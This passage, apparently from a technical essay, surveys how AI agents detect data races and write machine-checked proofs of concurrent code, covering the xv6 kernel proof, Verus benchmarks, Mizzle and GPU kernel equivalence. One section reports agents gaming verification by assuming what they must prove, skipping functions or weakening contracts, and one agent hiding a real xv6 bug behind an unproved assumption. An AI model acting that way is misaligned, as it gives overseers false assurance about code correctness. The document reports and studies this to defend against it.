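Gemini 3 had the highest F1 score of the 15 models, 74.89%, while most scored below 60% and Llama 3 70B scored only 8.80%. If Gemini 3's precision and recall were equal, it missed about 138 of the 549 races, and about a quarter of its reports were wrong. It would get the same score if it found only 60% of the races but made no false reports, so F1 alone doesn't show how far to trust a model when it reports no race.

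Newer models may do better, but both weaknesses seen in the benchmark are relevant to graph code. Models became less accurate when shared variables appeared many times, and they misjudged unusual synchronisation. A graph search uses its visited array throughout and may rely on a compare-and-swap to decide which thread can write to another location. The scores may also be too high, because the competition's programs are public and models may have seen some of them during training.

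In 2026, other researchers compared language models with conventional tools, including ThreadSanitizer, on more than 3,950 files containing over 1.4 million lines of code from benchmarks, Linux verification tasks and large real projects. A multi-stage agent had the highest F1 score, with much higher precision than the conventional tools and similar recall. It didn't need to compile or run the code. The models and the conventional tools produced false reports in different kinds of code, so using both could help.

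At this level of accuracy, language models are useful reviewers, especially for programs that sound analysers can't handle. If half of an agent's candidate programs have a race, and a model misses a quarter of the racy ones and wrongly rejects a tenth of the others, about 22% of the programs it accepts will be racy. In the earlier example, where a race spoiled 1% of runs, 49% of the programs that passed five output tests were racy.

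But 22% is far from a guarantee, and it is an average over a collection of programs, so the model may do much worse on a particular kind of code. If an agent keeps revising a program until the model accepts it, the revisions may select for races that the model misses. Using the same model to write and review the code adds to this risk, because it may repeat its own mistake in the review.

Sound analysers such as Goblint still offer more certainty than language models, despite Goblint's wrong verdicts. Goblint's method has a proof that covers every run, so a wrong acceptance points to a bug that its developers can find and fix. A language model's answer of "no race" usually comes without such a proof, and the explanation given with it may be wrong even if the answer is right.

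A model's report that a race exists is easier to check than a report that none exists. If the model identifies two conflicting lines, an agent can write a small test in which two threads execute them, then run it under ThreadSanitizer. If ThreadSanitizer detects the race, the programmer has evidence of it that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

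## Machine-checked proofs of concurrent systems code

Goblint's rules can't express why the ordinary writes in variant C of the breadth-first search are safe, but a programmer can state the reason in a proof, and a computer can check every step. Like a sound analyser's verdict, such a proof can cover every schedule and every graph, but it can also cover programs that an analyser has to reject. Writing proofs used to take experts so long that few concurrent programs had one, but AI agents now do much of this work.

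### Memory that a thread owns

Many proofs about concurrent programs use *concurrent separation logic*. A basic statement in this logic, such as `x ↦ 7`, means that location `x` contains 7 and that the thread holding the statement has sole permission to access `x`. A thread can keep this permission or hand it over, but can't copy it. Rust's mutable references work similarly, but a proof can use arguments that Rust's compiler can't check.

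The symbol `*` joins separate permissions. `x ↦ 7 * y ↦ 2` describes two different locations, while `x ↦ 7 * x ↦ 7` is impossible because `x` has only one permission. The logic then needs only a few rules:

```text
To read or write x:         hold  x ↦ (some value)
To start two threads:       divide the permissions between them
To call a function:         hand over the permissions it needs, keep the rest
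```

The last rule makes long proofs manageable because the proof of a function has to cover only the memory that function uses, and all other memory stays unchanged. A proof can also split a permission into read-only shares for several threads, but a thread needs all the shares to write.

### Invariants and ghost state

Cooperating threads have to share some memory. In the logic, an *invariant* is a statement that is always true, and it can include permissions. A thread may open an invariant for one atomic step and use its contents, but the invariant must be true again when the step ends.

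*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) illustrates this with a lock that protects a counter. The lock is a memory location that holds 0 when free and 1 when taken.

```text
Either  lock ↦ 0,  and the invariant also holds  count ↦ (some number)
or      lock ↦ 1,  and a thread has taken that permission
```

To take the lock, a thread atomically swaps in a 1 and reads the old value. If it was 0, the invariant held the counter's permission, and the thread can take it because the second line no longer requires it. The thread can now run `count++` as three separate steps without interference from other threads. To release the lock, it writes 0 and returns the permission to the invariant.

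Proofs also use *ghost state*, variables and tokens that exist only in the proof and take no time or memory when the program runs.

These rules exclude data races on ordinary memory. If a program can have a data race, some schedule leaves two threads both about to access the same location, at least one with a write and at least one with an ordinary access. The thread making the ordinary access must hold its own permission for the location, because only atomic steps may borrow permission from an invariant. The other thread also needs some permission, and a write requires all of it. Together the threads would need more permission than exists, so no schedule can reach that point.

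### Why variant C claims each vertex once

In variant C, a thread claims a vertex with a compare-and-swap, writes its distance, and uses `atomic_fetch_add` to get a slot in the queue. The proof needs an invariant for each vertex and another for the queue. A ghost token, `ticket(v)`, records the right to add vertex `v` to the queue. Each vertex has only one ticket, so at most *n* tickets exist.

```text
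For each vertex v:
    either  visited[v] = 0,  and the invariant holds
                             dist[v] ↦ (anything)  and  ticket(v)
    or      visited[v] = 1

For the queue:
    count = k,  and the invariant holds k tickets
                and permission to write slots k to n−1
```

If the compare-and-swap succeeds, the flag was 0, so the invariant held the ticket and the permission for `dist[v]`. The thread sets the flag to 1 and takes both. Any other thread that tries to claim `v` finds a 1 and gets neither, so the ordinary write to `dist[v]` is safe.

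Next, `atomic_fetch_add` returns the old count, *k*, and raises the count to *k* + 1. In the same step, the thread transfers its ticket to the queue's invariant, which now holds *k* + 1 tickets. Only *n* tickets exist, so *k* + 1 is at most *n* and slot *k* lies inside the queue. The thread then takes permission to write that slot. At the barrier, the threads give up their permissions for the slots they wrote, and each receives a read-only share of the whole queue.

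The same proof fails for variant A with atomic accesses. Reading 0 leaves the flag at 0, so the thread has to leave the ticket and the permission in the invariant. By the time it writes 1, another thread may have taken both. The proof also fails for variant B with atomic accesses, because writing back 32 clears bit 3. The invariant for vertex 3 would then need the permission that another thread has already taken.

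This proof shows that variant C has no data race on `dist` or the queue and that the queue can't overflow. It doesn't show that the distances are correct, because the invariant allows any value in `dist[v]`. Proving that they are would take further invariants about paths in the graph.

The argument also holds only if every edge refers to an existing vertex. With a proof tool, the programmer has to state this as a precondition, so the code that loads the graph has to check it.

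### Iris and Verus

Iris is a framework for concurrent separation logic that researchers at MPI-SWS and Aarhus University first released in 2015. It runs inside Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. A person or an agent writes a proof as a series of commands, and a small central part of Rocq checks the result. Users can define their own ghost state and derive new rules from existing ones. RustBelt, a safety proof for part of Rust, uses Iris.

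Verus applies similar ideas to Rust source code. The programmer writes what a function requires and what it guarantees, and Verus turns the code and these conditions into a problem for an automatic theorem prover. If the prover needs help, the programmer adds intermediate facts. Permissions and ghost tokens do not appear in the compiled program. In the source code they are Rust values, so Rust's ownership rules already stop code from copying them.

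For data that several threads share, Verus offers *tokenised state machines*. The programmer describes an abstract version of the protocol and the tokens that threads can hold. For variant C, it could look like this:

```text
State:       claimed, a set of vertices
Transition:  claim(v) requires that v is not in claimed,
             then adds v and creates ticket(v)
Invariant:   each vertex in claimed has exactly one ticket
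Link:        visited[v] = 1 exactly when v is in claimed
```

The programmer proves that every transition preserves the invariant, then attaches ghost code to the compare-and-swap. If the compare-and-swap succeeds, the ghost code performs `claim(v)`. Verus would reject the same ghost code after variant A's atomic write, because `v` might already be in `claimed`.

Anyone relying on a Verus proof has to trust Verus, its theorem prover and the Rust compiler. Iris proofs rely on Rocq's much smaller checker, but they also depend on an accurate model of the programming language or the processor.

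CortenMM, a memory manager for operating systems presented in 2025, lets several processor cores change the tables that map a program's addresses to physical memory. Its developers used Verus to verify the basic operations and the locking protocols.

### Agents verify the xv6 kernel

The largest result with agents is a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, runs on several cores, and includes a file system that should survive power failures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed agents running in Claude Code and had a complete proof after 102 days.

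The main theorem describes what can appear on the console. For example, if the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem holds for all interleavings of the cores, even if the power fails at any moment. To satisfy it, the kernel has to schedule processes, manage memory and store files correctly. The proof also covers seven user programs, including the shell.

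The proof is about the kernel's compiled machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It can also show that a "benign" race is safe in the compiled code, which the C source alone can't establish. For example, one of xv6's lock checks uses an ordinary read of a field that another core may be writing. This is a data race under the C rules, but the proof shows that the instructions the compiler chose are safe.

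Recompiling the kernel can break the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof for 26 new versions of the source code. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, but one took 12.2 hours.

The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. Tools generated 331,000 of those lines, and agents wrote the rest. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, mostly short, and spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers.

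Agents were good at completing proofs once the specification and invariants were clear, but poor at choosing useful abstractions and deciding which invariant should own which data. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard its work and start again with a more precise goal. A project like this still needs people who understand concurrency well.

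### The bugs the proof exposed

The work found 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program `grep`. The table lists the kernel bugs. An inode is the record that describes a file on disk.

| Kernel bug | Possible effect | Needs an unlucky interleaving |
|---|---|---|
| Freed an inode before dropping the last reference | An inode stays lost until a reboot | Yes |
| Scheduler could turn interrupts back on | A core sleeps although a process is ready | Yes |
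| Changed a process's parent without the right lock | Conflicting updates | Yes |
| Two output paths used no common lock | The serial port's buffer overflows | Yes |
| Didn't clear old instructions from the processor's cache | A process runs another program's code | No |
| Allowed new files in deleted directories | The kernel crashes | No |
| Didn't limit the number of links to a file | The kernel crashes | No |
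| Didn't log a partly completed write | A file's contents change later | No |
| Omitted a processor setting at start-up | The kernel can't handle some memory traps | No |
| `kill(0)` marked an unused process slot | A future process dies at once | No |

The inode bug is a race condition that a race detector would probably miss, because the conflicting accesses happen under locks. One process deletes a file and marks its inode as free, but still holds a reference to the inode. Before the first process drops that reference, a second process creates a file and receives the same inode. If the second process then deletes its file while the first still holds the reference, it leaves the inode for the first process to free. The first process has already completed its freeing step, so it only drops the reference, and the inode stays marked as in use even though it belongs to no file.

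Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the kernel to drop the reference first, but were unsure whether this would break something else in the file system. They proved the changed kernel correct, then added the fix to the official xv6 code.

Ownership exposed the parent bug directly, because the function held the process's own lock but the permission to write the parent field belonged to a different lock's invariant, so the proof could not continue. In the serial-port bug, each output path had a valid proof by itself. Only when the researchers combined the proofs did they find that two locks were both treated as owning the same device.

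The last bug in the table violated none of the kernel's invariants. The researchers noticed it when they had to write down what `kill` was supposed to do.

### What the xv6 theorem leaves out

The theorem is a *safety* property, so it rules out bad outputs but doesn't guarantee any output. A kernel that hung forever would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond, but did not prove that it always will. The theorem also doesn't rule out information leaks between processes.

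The theorem also assumes that a core's writes become visible to other cores in the order the core made them. The standard RISC-V rules allow processors to reorder writes, and the theorem doesn't cover xv6 on processors that do.

The first version of the proof made a stronger assumption, that the cores took turns accessing memory. The researchers then compared their model with an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies, including memory behaviour that the model did not allow, so they weakened the assumption and revised the proof. The earlier proof had passed Rocq's checks, but it described a simpler machine than the ones people use. The proof work also exposed a bug in the official RISC-V model that let one core restore a memory mapping another had just removed.

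### How well agents write Verus proofs

*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems. Each task included working code and a specification but not the proof. With the better of two agent designs for each model, o4-mini solved 41% of the tasks, GPT-5 55%, Claude Sonnet 4 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 81%. Earlier researchers had reported at most 20% for GPT-4o on three verified systems.

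Memory of published proofs can't explain the whole result. Sonnet 4.5 solved 83% of the tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system whose code became public only after the model's release. It also completed 23 of 25 Atmosphere functions that human experts had not finished.

These results provide little evidence about concurrency, because the benchmark behind them leaves out tokenised state machines and Verus's permission-based interfaces. Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *VerusWeave*, built a benchmark for concurrency proofs. They removed proof code from four projects and asked agents to restore it within 20 minutes. In some tasks, agents had to restore the ghost code at an atomic operation, and in others, the proof that a state machine's transition preserves its invariants.

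With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, four agent programs repaired 75–85% of the 75 focused tasks but only 29–47% of 17 complete modules. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making one. Most of the drop could also come from the number of gaps, since a module has about four on average and an agent must fill them all to succeed. If an agent filled each gap independently at the success rate for focused tasks, it would complete roughly 35–53% of the modules.

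The seven focused tasks that no agent solved all involved atomic operations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later solved five of them, but only one of the seven modules that no agent had completed. Neither benchmark paper includes the strongest models of late 2026, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 prove all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules. It also proved all 217 lemmas they selected from RustBelt's work on Rust's standard libraries. The agent could try each lemma up to 30 times. People had already written the lemmas, which is a large part of the work, and the model may have seen the public proofs during training. However, it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet transferred to Iris's unfinished version for Lean, another proof assistant.

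Cheaper models are improving too. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 6.9 million verified programs. With many attempts each, this model solved 49% of the VeruSAGE tasks and Sonnet 4.5 solved 54%, but this model's cost was 2% of Sonnet 4.5's.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker compares a program with its specification, so it can expose a specification that the code doesn't meet, but not one that the code meets and that fails to describe what people want. In Atmosphere, a lemma stated that after the first item is removed from a sequence, the rest never contains that item's value. The sequence `[1, 1]` is a counterexample. After several failed attempts, Sonnet 4.5 identified the missing condition that no value occurs twice. It suggested changes to five lemmas in the same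 file, and human experts agreed with all five.

A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed even though the program is wrong. Suppose a programmer specifies breadth-first search by requiring that the source has distance 0 and that the distances of adjacent vertices differ by at most 1. A program that writes 0 for every vertex satisfies both conditions.

A specification can also be *vacuous*, meaning that it holds only because it never applies. For example, a function's precondition might require the same memory permission twice. No caller can satisfy that precondition, so a proof can establish anything about the function's behaviour.

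Kaashoek and Zeldovich guard against this with an *adequacy theorem*, which turns the separation-logic proof into a plain statement about the machine. To prove it, they must establish every invariant from the machine's starting state. If the kernel relied on a function with an impossible precondition, this final proof would fail.

That safeguard doesn't check whether the final statement is the right one. The agents proved a theorem about recovering files after a crash, but it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover files that a crash might have damaged. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers discovered it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

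Agents may also change the task to make a proof succeed. While working on xv6, one agent altered the kernel and added an unproved assumption, which hid a real bug. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues found that when agents had no tool to detect cheating, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. The models assumed what they had to prove, told Verus to skip a function, or weakened the function's contract. When the agents could run a checker for such changes, the rate fell below 1.5% for every model.

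Ribeiro and colleagues accept an agent's repair only if Verus verifies it in a fresh environment and a separate tool finds no forbidden change to the code, specifications or contracts. Agents may not add assumptions or mark existing functions as trusted. Kan and colleagues block admitted proofs and new axioms, and check that no lemma has disappeared. For xv6, a Rocq command lists every axiom the final theorem depends on.

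All these checks assume that people approved the original specification. If an agent writes both the program and its specification, there is no approved specification to compare them with. When the agent is optimising existing code, the old program can sometimes serve as the specification. Otherwise, a person has to read the new specification. For xv6's console theorem, that means reading 4,627 lines of definitions and a RISC-V model of about 21,000 lines, which is a lot but far less than 1.6 million lines.

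### Proving that a reported bug is real

A reviewer may also want proof that a program is wrong, especially when language models produce many false bug reports. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) presents a logic for such proofs, built on Iris. It is used to show that at least one schedule reaches a fault, whereas ordinary separation logic is used to show that every schedule is safe. The agent chooses which thread runs next, and Rocq checks that the program allows each step.

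If variant A were written in OCaml, the language that Mizzle supports, the core of a proof could be very short:

```text
Thread 1 reads 0 from visited[v].   It is about to write visited[v].
Thread 2 reaches the same vertex.   It is about to read visited[v].
Both accesses are ordinary and one is a write, so this is a data race.
```

Proving that a program has a race doesn't require the threads to collide in a test, so a rare race is no harder to prove. Moine and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 34 small programs with data races and 23 data structures with planted faults. It proved the bug in every case on all three attempts, at an average cost of $0.43 for a race and $0.71 for a faulty data structure. The model was told that each program had a bug, so the experiment measures its ability to prove bugs, not to find them.

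ThreadSanitizer reported the race in 31 of the 34 racy programs when the researchers ran each one 100 times. In one of the other three, the race was between two loop iterations that the parallel library normally runs on the same thread. Mizzle's proof lets each iteration run on its own thread, because a program shouldn't depend on how the library groups them. The proof therefore shows a fault that doesn't appear under the current settings but could if they changed.

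An agent also used Mizzle on Saturn, an OCaml library of concurrent data structures, and found two previously unknown bugs. One can make a function return the wrong size for a hash table while other threads are adding and removing items. Even in a test designed to trigger it, the error appeared in only about 1 run in 20,000.

Moine and colleagues proved that every bug that can occur in their model of OCaml has a Mizzle proof, but an agent may fail to find the proof, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the program is correct. In the model, threads take turns accessing memory, so Mizzle can't confirm a bug that appears only when a processor reorders memory accesses. It also can't find a use after free, because OCaml programs don't free memory themselves.

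## Proving a faster program equivalent, or checking each answer

An agent that optimises code usually starts from a program people already use. If they trust that program's results, it can serve as the specification, and the agent only has to prove that the new program behaves the same way. For some problems, another option is to check each answer as the program produces it, without proving anything about the program.

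### Translation validation

Compilers also replace old code with faster code, and proving an optimiser correct for every program is very hard. *Translation validation* instead checks each result separately, by comparing the code before and after the optimisation. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that does this for the compiler framework LLVM. Its developers ran it on LLVM's own tests and found 47 new bugs.

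Alive2 turns both versions of a function into a logical formula, and an automatic solver looks for an input on which the new version does something the old one could not. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a valid change. The old code shifts the number 4 to the right by `x` places and keeps only the last bit. In binary, 4 is 100, so that bit is 1 only when `x` is 2, and the compiler can replace both steps with the test `x == 2`.

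The faster version doesn't have to be equivalent to the original. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change the meaning of code in ways the language allows. For example, a C compiler may replace `x + 1 > x` with `true` when `x` is a signed integer. On most processors the two differ when `x` is the largest possible integer, but C allows the replacement because the addition overflows, which is undefined behaviour. Alive2 therefore checks *refinement*, which means that the new code may only behave in ways the original allowed. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also define refinement in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*. LLVM marks results such as an overflowed sum as "poison", and they do harm only if the program goes on to use them.

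```text
For every input, if the old code
    has immediate undefined behaviour:  the new code may do anything
    returns a poison value:             the new code may return any value
    returns an ordinary value:          the new code must return the same value
```

Like a bounded model checker, Alive2 covers only a fixed number of iterations of each loop. It can also run out of time: of 30 valid changes without loops, it verified 20 and timed out on 10.

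Liao and colleagues overcome these limits with a language model and the proof assistant Lean. For each change, their system searches for both a proof that it is valid and a counterexample, and stops when Lean accepts either. It proved all 74 valid changes in their collection and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. The collection includes 28 changes to simple loops, and the proofs for the valid ones cover any number of iterations.

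An optimiser that relies on an automatic checker can keep only the changes the checker accepts. According to Ye and colleagues, Alive2 accepts just 38.2% of the test programs for LLM-Vectorizer, which uses a language model to rewrite loops so that the processor handles several elements at once. T-LLM, a system by Fazel, Gamage and colleagues (2026), pairs the bounded model checker CBMC with a language model that acts as a judge. Ye and colleagues give its false-acceptance rate as 33.8%. If this is the share of wrong programs that it accepts, and half of an agent's candidates are wrong, at least a quarter of the programs that pass will be wrong, so a judge's approval can't replace a proof.

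### Proofs that a new function equals the old one

Ye and colleagues let agents change whole algorithms. They give an agent a function written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The agent has to supply a faster function and a proof that it returns the same result as the original on every input. Lean checks the proof in a fresh copy of the project, so the agent can't alter the original function or add assumptions.

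With this check, the agent can safely see the benchmark inputs. It may write a fast path for them, but the proof must still show that the program gives the right answer on every other input. For example, a graph program could use 32-bit indices when the graph is small enough and fall back to the old code otherwise.

Using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents found faster versions of 156 of 189 functions. The median speedup was only 1.12 times, but 38 functions became more than twice as fast. An earlier study measured an average "speedup" of 1.12 times between identical programs, so a gain of that size can be noise. Ye and colleagues reduced that risk by timing each pair of versions nine times in alternating order.

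One of the functions finds the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest increasing list one can make by deleting some numbers. For `[2, 5, 3, 4]`, the answer is 3, from 2, 3 and 4. The old function tries both taking and skipping each number that is larger than the last one it took. On an increasing list of 30 numbers, it explores about a billion combinations.

The agent's version works backwards through the list. For each number, it records the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there.

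```text
4:  1
3:  1 + 1 = 2    (3, then 4)
5:  1            (nothing larger follows)
2:  1 + 2 = 3    (2, then the subsequence that starts at 3)
```

The largest entry is the answer. A list of 30 numbers takes fewer than 500 lookups. On the test inputs, the new function ran about 4,468 times as fast as the old one.

The proof has to connect two functions that track different quantities. The old program's `search(rest, last)` returns the best length still obtainable from the remaining numbers after taking `last`. The new program's `query(table(rest), last)` returns the largest table entry for a number greater than `last`. The agent proved by induction on the length of the list that the two are equal for every list and every value of `last`.

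```text
The list is empty:
    both return 0
The list is x followed by rest, and x > last:
    search = max(1 + search(rest, x),        search(rest, last))
    query  = max(1 + query(table(rest), x),  query(table(rest), last))
The list is x followed by rest, and x ≤ last:
    search = search(rest, last)
    query  = query(table(rest), last)
```

The induction assumes that `search` and `query` agree on the shorter list `rest`, so the matching terms are equal, and so are the results. The case where the function has not yet taken a number works the same way as the case `x > last`. If the agent had tried to prove only that starting case, the induction would have failed, because the old function changes `last` as soon as it takes a number.

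A new function proved equal to the old one also has any mistakes the old one had. If the old function returned the wrong length for a list with repeated numbers, the new one would too.

### Whole applications

Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues had agents translate existing C, C++, Go and Rust programs into it. In 17 of these applications, agents found 92 rewrites that they could prove equivalent to the original code. The rewritten functions ran 1.86 times as fast on average, but the applications ran only 1.12 times as fast, because most of their code had not changed. For example, if a function takes a fifth of the running time, doubling its speed makes the whole program only 1.11 times as fast.

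The optimised Lean applications still ran at about 0.15 times the speed of the original programs, and they ran faster than the originals in only three of 51 test scenarios. At present, the method makes a slow, provable version of a program somewhat faster, but a user who needs speed would usually keep the original.

The proofs also start from the Lean translation, so they guarantee nothing about the C version. Only tests connect the translation to the original program. Across 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the tests that the originals passed.

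Automatic translation could close part of this gap. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) uses tools that turn safe Rust into Lean functions. A programmer can then prove a property in Lean and run the original Rust at full speed, but has to trust the translation tools. The method does not cover unsafe Rust, and people had to find the loop invariants.

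Ye and colleagues' proofs cover functions whose whole effect Lean can describe, such as calculations and updates to an array that nothing else uses. They don't cover reading files, network access or calls to code in other languages. They also don't cover threads that share memory, so a parallel graph search is outside their scope. Ye and colleagues say that proofs about concurrent programs would have to replace equality with a relation over the behaviour that callers can observe.

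### Refinement for parallel programs

A parallel program can have several valid results for the same input. Suppose a breadth-first search also records each vertex's *parent*, the neighbour from which a thread first reached it. If vertices *a* and *b* are both on the frontier and next to *v*, variant C may record either one as the parent of *v*. Two runs of the same program can differ, so it makes no sense to require a new program to always match the old one.

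Refinement instead requires every result of the new program to be a possible result of the old one. A new version that always chooses *a* would satisfy this. If the old version always chose *a* and the new one might choose either, the new one would not be a refinement, even though its distances were correct. A user who needs only the distances could ask for a proof about those alone, but would then have to decide what else callers might rely on, which amounts to writing a small specification that could itself be wrong.

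A program that never finishes has no results, so it would also satisfy this rule. *Simuliris* (Gäher, Sammler and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a condition about termination. If the new program can run forever under a *fair* scheduler, one that never leaves a thread waiting indefinitely for its turn, the old program must be able to do so too. Without fairness, this condition would be too weak, because many correct programs would run forever if the scheduler permanently stopped running a thread that the others were waiting for. A compiler could use that unrealistic case to justify adding a real endless loop.

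Simuliris is a framework for proving such refinements in concurrent separation logic. One of its examples moves two reads out of a loop.

```c
// Old code
int i = 0, sum = *y;
while (i != *x) { i += 1; sum += *y; }

// New code
int n = *x, m = *y;
int i = 0, sum = m;
while (i != n) { i += 1; sum += m; }
```

If another thread changed `*x` and then `*y` just as this code started, the faster version could add the old value of `*x` to the new value of `*y` and return a sum that the original never could. But those writes would race with the reads, so the compiler may assume that no other thread makes them. In the proof, the ordinary read of `*x` provides permission for that location, and the permission lasts throughout the loop because the loop contains no synchronisation.

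Atomic reads make such changes harder to justify. *Verifying Optimizations of Concurrent Programs* (Zha, Liang and Feng, 2022) shows that moving a read out of a loop is not obviously correct under a weak memory model. If the loop also contains an atomic read that synchronises with another thread, a later ordinary read may have to return a newer value, which it would miss if moved ahead of the loop.

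The rule about undefined behaviour also makes it risky to use an old parallel program as the specification. Variant A has a data race when two threads can reach the same vertex, so under the C++ rules any program refines it on such a graph. An agent could replace it with code that returns random distances there and still have a valid proof. The reviewer has to either establish that the old program has no data races or use a simple sequential version as the specification.

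### Equivalence of GPU kernels

Two parallel programs can still be compared by checking that their results are equal if each program gives the same result on every schedule. Many GPU kernels for machine learning do, because their threads work on separate data between barriers. Volta, the tool in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, relies on this property. It runs each kernel under one schedule, with symbols instead of numbers, so the outputs are formulas. It also reports any race or deadlock. If there is none, a theorem guarantees that every other schedule produces the same formulas. Volta then checks whether the formulas from the old and new kernels are equal.

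For example, a simple softmax kernel divides each `exp(x[i])` by the sum of all of them. An optimised kernel first subtracts the largest input, `M`, from every `x[i]`:

```text
exp(x[i] − M) / sum of exp(x[j] − M)  =  exp(x[i]) / sum of exp(x[j])
```

The factor `exp(−M)` appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so Volta accepts the change. Volta checked every pair of kernels in its evaluation in under three minutes. It needs the number of threads, the array sizes, every address and every branch in advance, so it can't handle sorting kernels, whose steps depend on the data. It also can't handle a graph search that accesses `visited[edges[j]]`, because the address depends on the values in `edges`.

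In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) have agents write Lean proofs that a kernel matches its PyTorch version. Their system first requires a proof that no thread writes to data that another thread accesses before the next barrier. Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five of the more complex benchmark kernels. The system also rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had planted a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also tried ten kernels from widely used software, after small adaptations, and verified nine. In the tenth, one thread reads a neighbouring value while another thread may be writing it, then discards what it read. The race can't change the output as long as the compiler translates the code literally, so tests would not reveal it. They call the race benign but reject the kernel because their proof that one schedule can represent all the others assumes the program has no races.

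LARK does not accept kernels with atomic operations, so it could not verify a GPU translation of variant C. It also models the machine as having unlimited memory, so a kernel that writes past the end of an array can still have a valid equivalence proof. Memory safety needs a separate check.

Both systems treat numbers as exact. In single precision, `exp(100)` is too large to represent, so the simple softmax kernel returns an invalid value for an input of 100, while the optimised one works. An agent could replace the optimised kernel with the simple one, and the formulas would still be equal. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports AI-written kernels that passed both ordinary tests and proofs over exact numbers but were wrong in floating-point arithmetic.

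### Checking the answer instead of the program

A *certifying algorithm* returns an answer together with a certificate, extra information that lets a simple checker confirm the answer. The checker runs every time the program runs, so it covers the user's own graph, processor and schedule. The check doesn't depend on how the program found the answer, or on whether a person or an agent wrote the program.

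For breadth-first search on an undirected graph, the distances need no extra certificate. They are correct exactly when they satisfy these conditions, where a *reached* vertex is one that has a distance:

```text
1. The source has distance 0.
2. If an edge joins two reached vertices, their distances differ by at most 1.
3. Every reached vertex except the source has a neighbour exactly 1 step closer.
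4. No edge joins a reached vertex to an unreached one.
```

Suppose a path of *k* edges leads from the source to `v`. By condition 4, every vertex on it is reached, and by conditions 1 and 2, `dist` rises by at most 1 per edge, so `dist[v]` is at most *k*. This holds for the shortest path too, so `dist[v]` can't be larger than the true distance.

`dist[v]` can't be smaller than the true distance either. Starting from `v`, condition 3 always leads to a neighbour one step closer to the source. The distances keep falling, so this walk never repeats a vertex and must stop in a finite graph. It can stop only at the source, which has distance 0, so it takes exactly `dist[v]` steps and traces a real path of that length. Condition 4 also shows that no path leads from the source to an unreached vertex.

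Condition 3 rejects the earlier program that writes 0 for every vertex. Condition 2 catches the lost bit in variant B, because vertex 3 ends up with distance 7 but has a neighbour at distance 4. Variant A's duplicates correctly pass, as long as the distances are right.

The checker visits each vertex and edge a fixed number of times, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph. A plain sequential search also takes linear time, and a tester could compare its distances with the parallel program's. Unlike that search, the checker needs no queue and can work in any order, so each thread can check its own share of the vertices. The threads only read the graph and the distances, so they can't race on them.

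### Why minimum cuts are harder to certify

VieCut, the program that Claude Opus 5 sped up, solves a problem with a much larger certificate. If the program reports which side of the cut each vertex is on, a checker can add up the weights of the edges between the sides in linear time. This proves that a cut of that weight exists, but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

If a race in VieCut lost part of an edge's weight and made the reported value too low, the checker's sum would reveal the error. But the checker would miss a wrong merge that hid the smallest cut, because the larger cut that VieCut reports really exists.

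To rule out a smaller cut, the program has to prove a lower bound on cut size. One way is to replace each edge with two directed edges, one in each direction, and choose a root vertex. The program then finds *arborescences*, which are directed trees that lead from the root to every other vertex. Any cut leaves some vertices on the side without the root, and each arborescence needs an edge that crosses to that side. If *k* arborescences share no directed edge, every cut therefore has at least *k* edges.

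In a ring of four vertices, for instance, two arborescences are enough:

```text
Clockwise:        1 → 2 → 3 → 4
Anticlockwise:    1 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

The two arborescences share no directed edge, so every cut of the ring has at least two edges. Removing any two edges splits the ring, so the minimum cut is 2. Jack Edmonds proved in 1973 that a set of arborescences that share no directed edge, called a *packing*, always exists with as many arborescences as the minimum cut has edges. An edge of weight *w* counts as *w* separate edges.

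Each arborescence has one edge fewer than the graph has vertices. A single arborescence is enough when the minimum cut is 1, as it is for more than half of VieCut's real-world test graphs. But for the artificial graph with 8,000 vertices and a minimum cut of about 160 million, a packing written out in full would contain more than a trillion edges. A program can store identical arborescences once with a count, but the certificate may still be much larger than the graph. VieCut would also need extra code to find the packing, and running that code could take more time than the agent saved.

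### Trusting the answer of a program that races

An answer that passes a correct check is right even if the program that produced it has a data race, provided the check uses undamaged data. If the queue in variant A overflows and overwrites part of the edge list, the search may return correct distances for the damaged graph, and a checker that reads the same memory will accept them.

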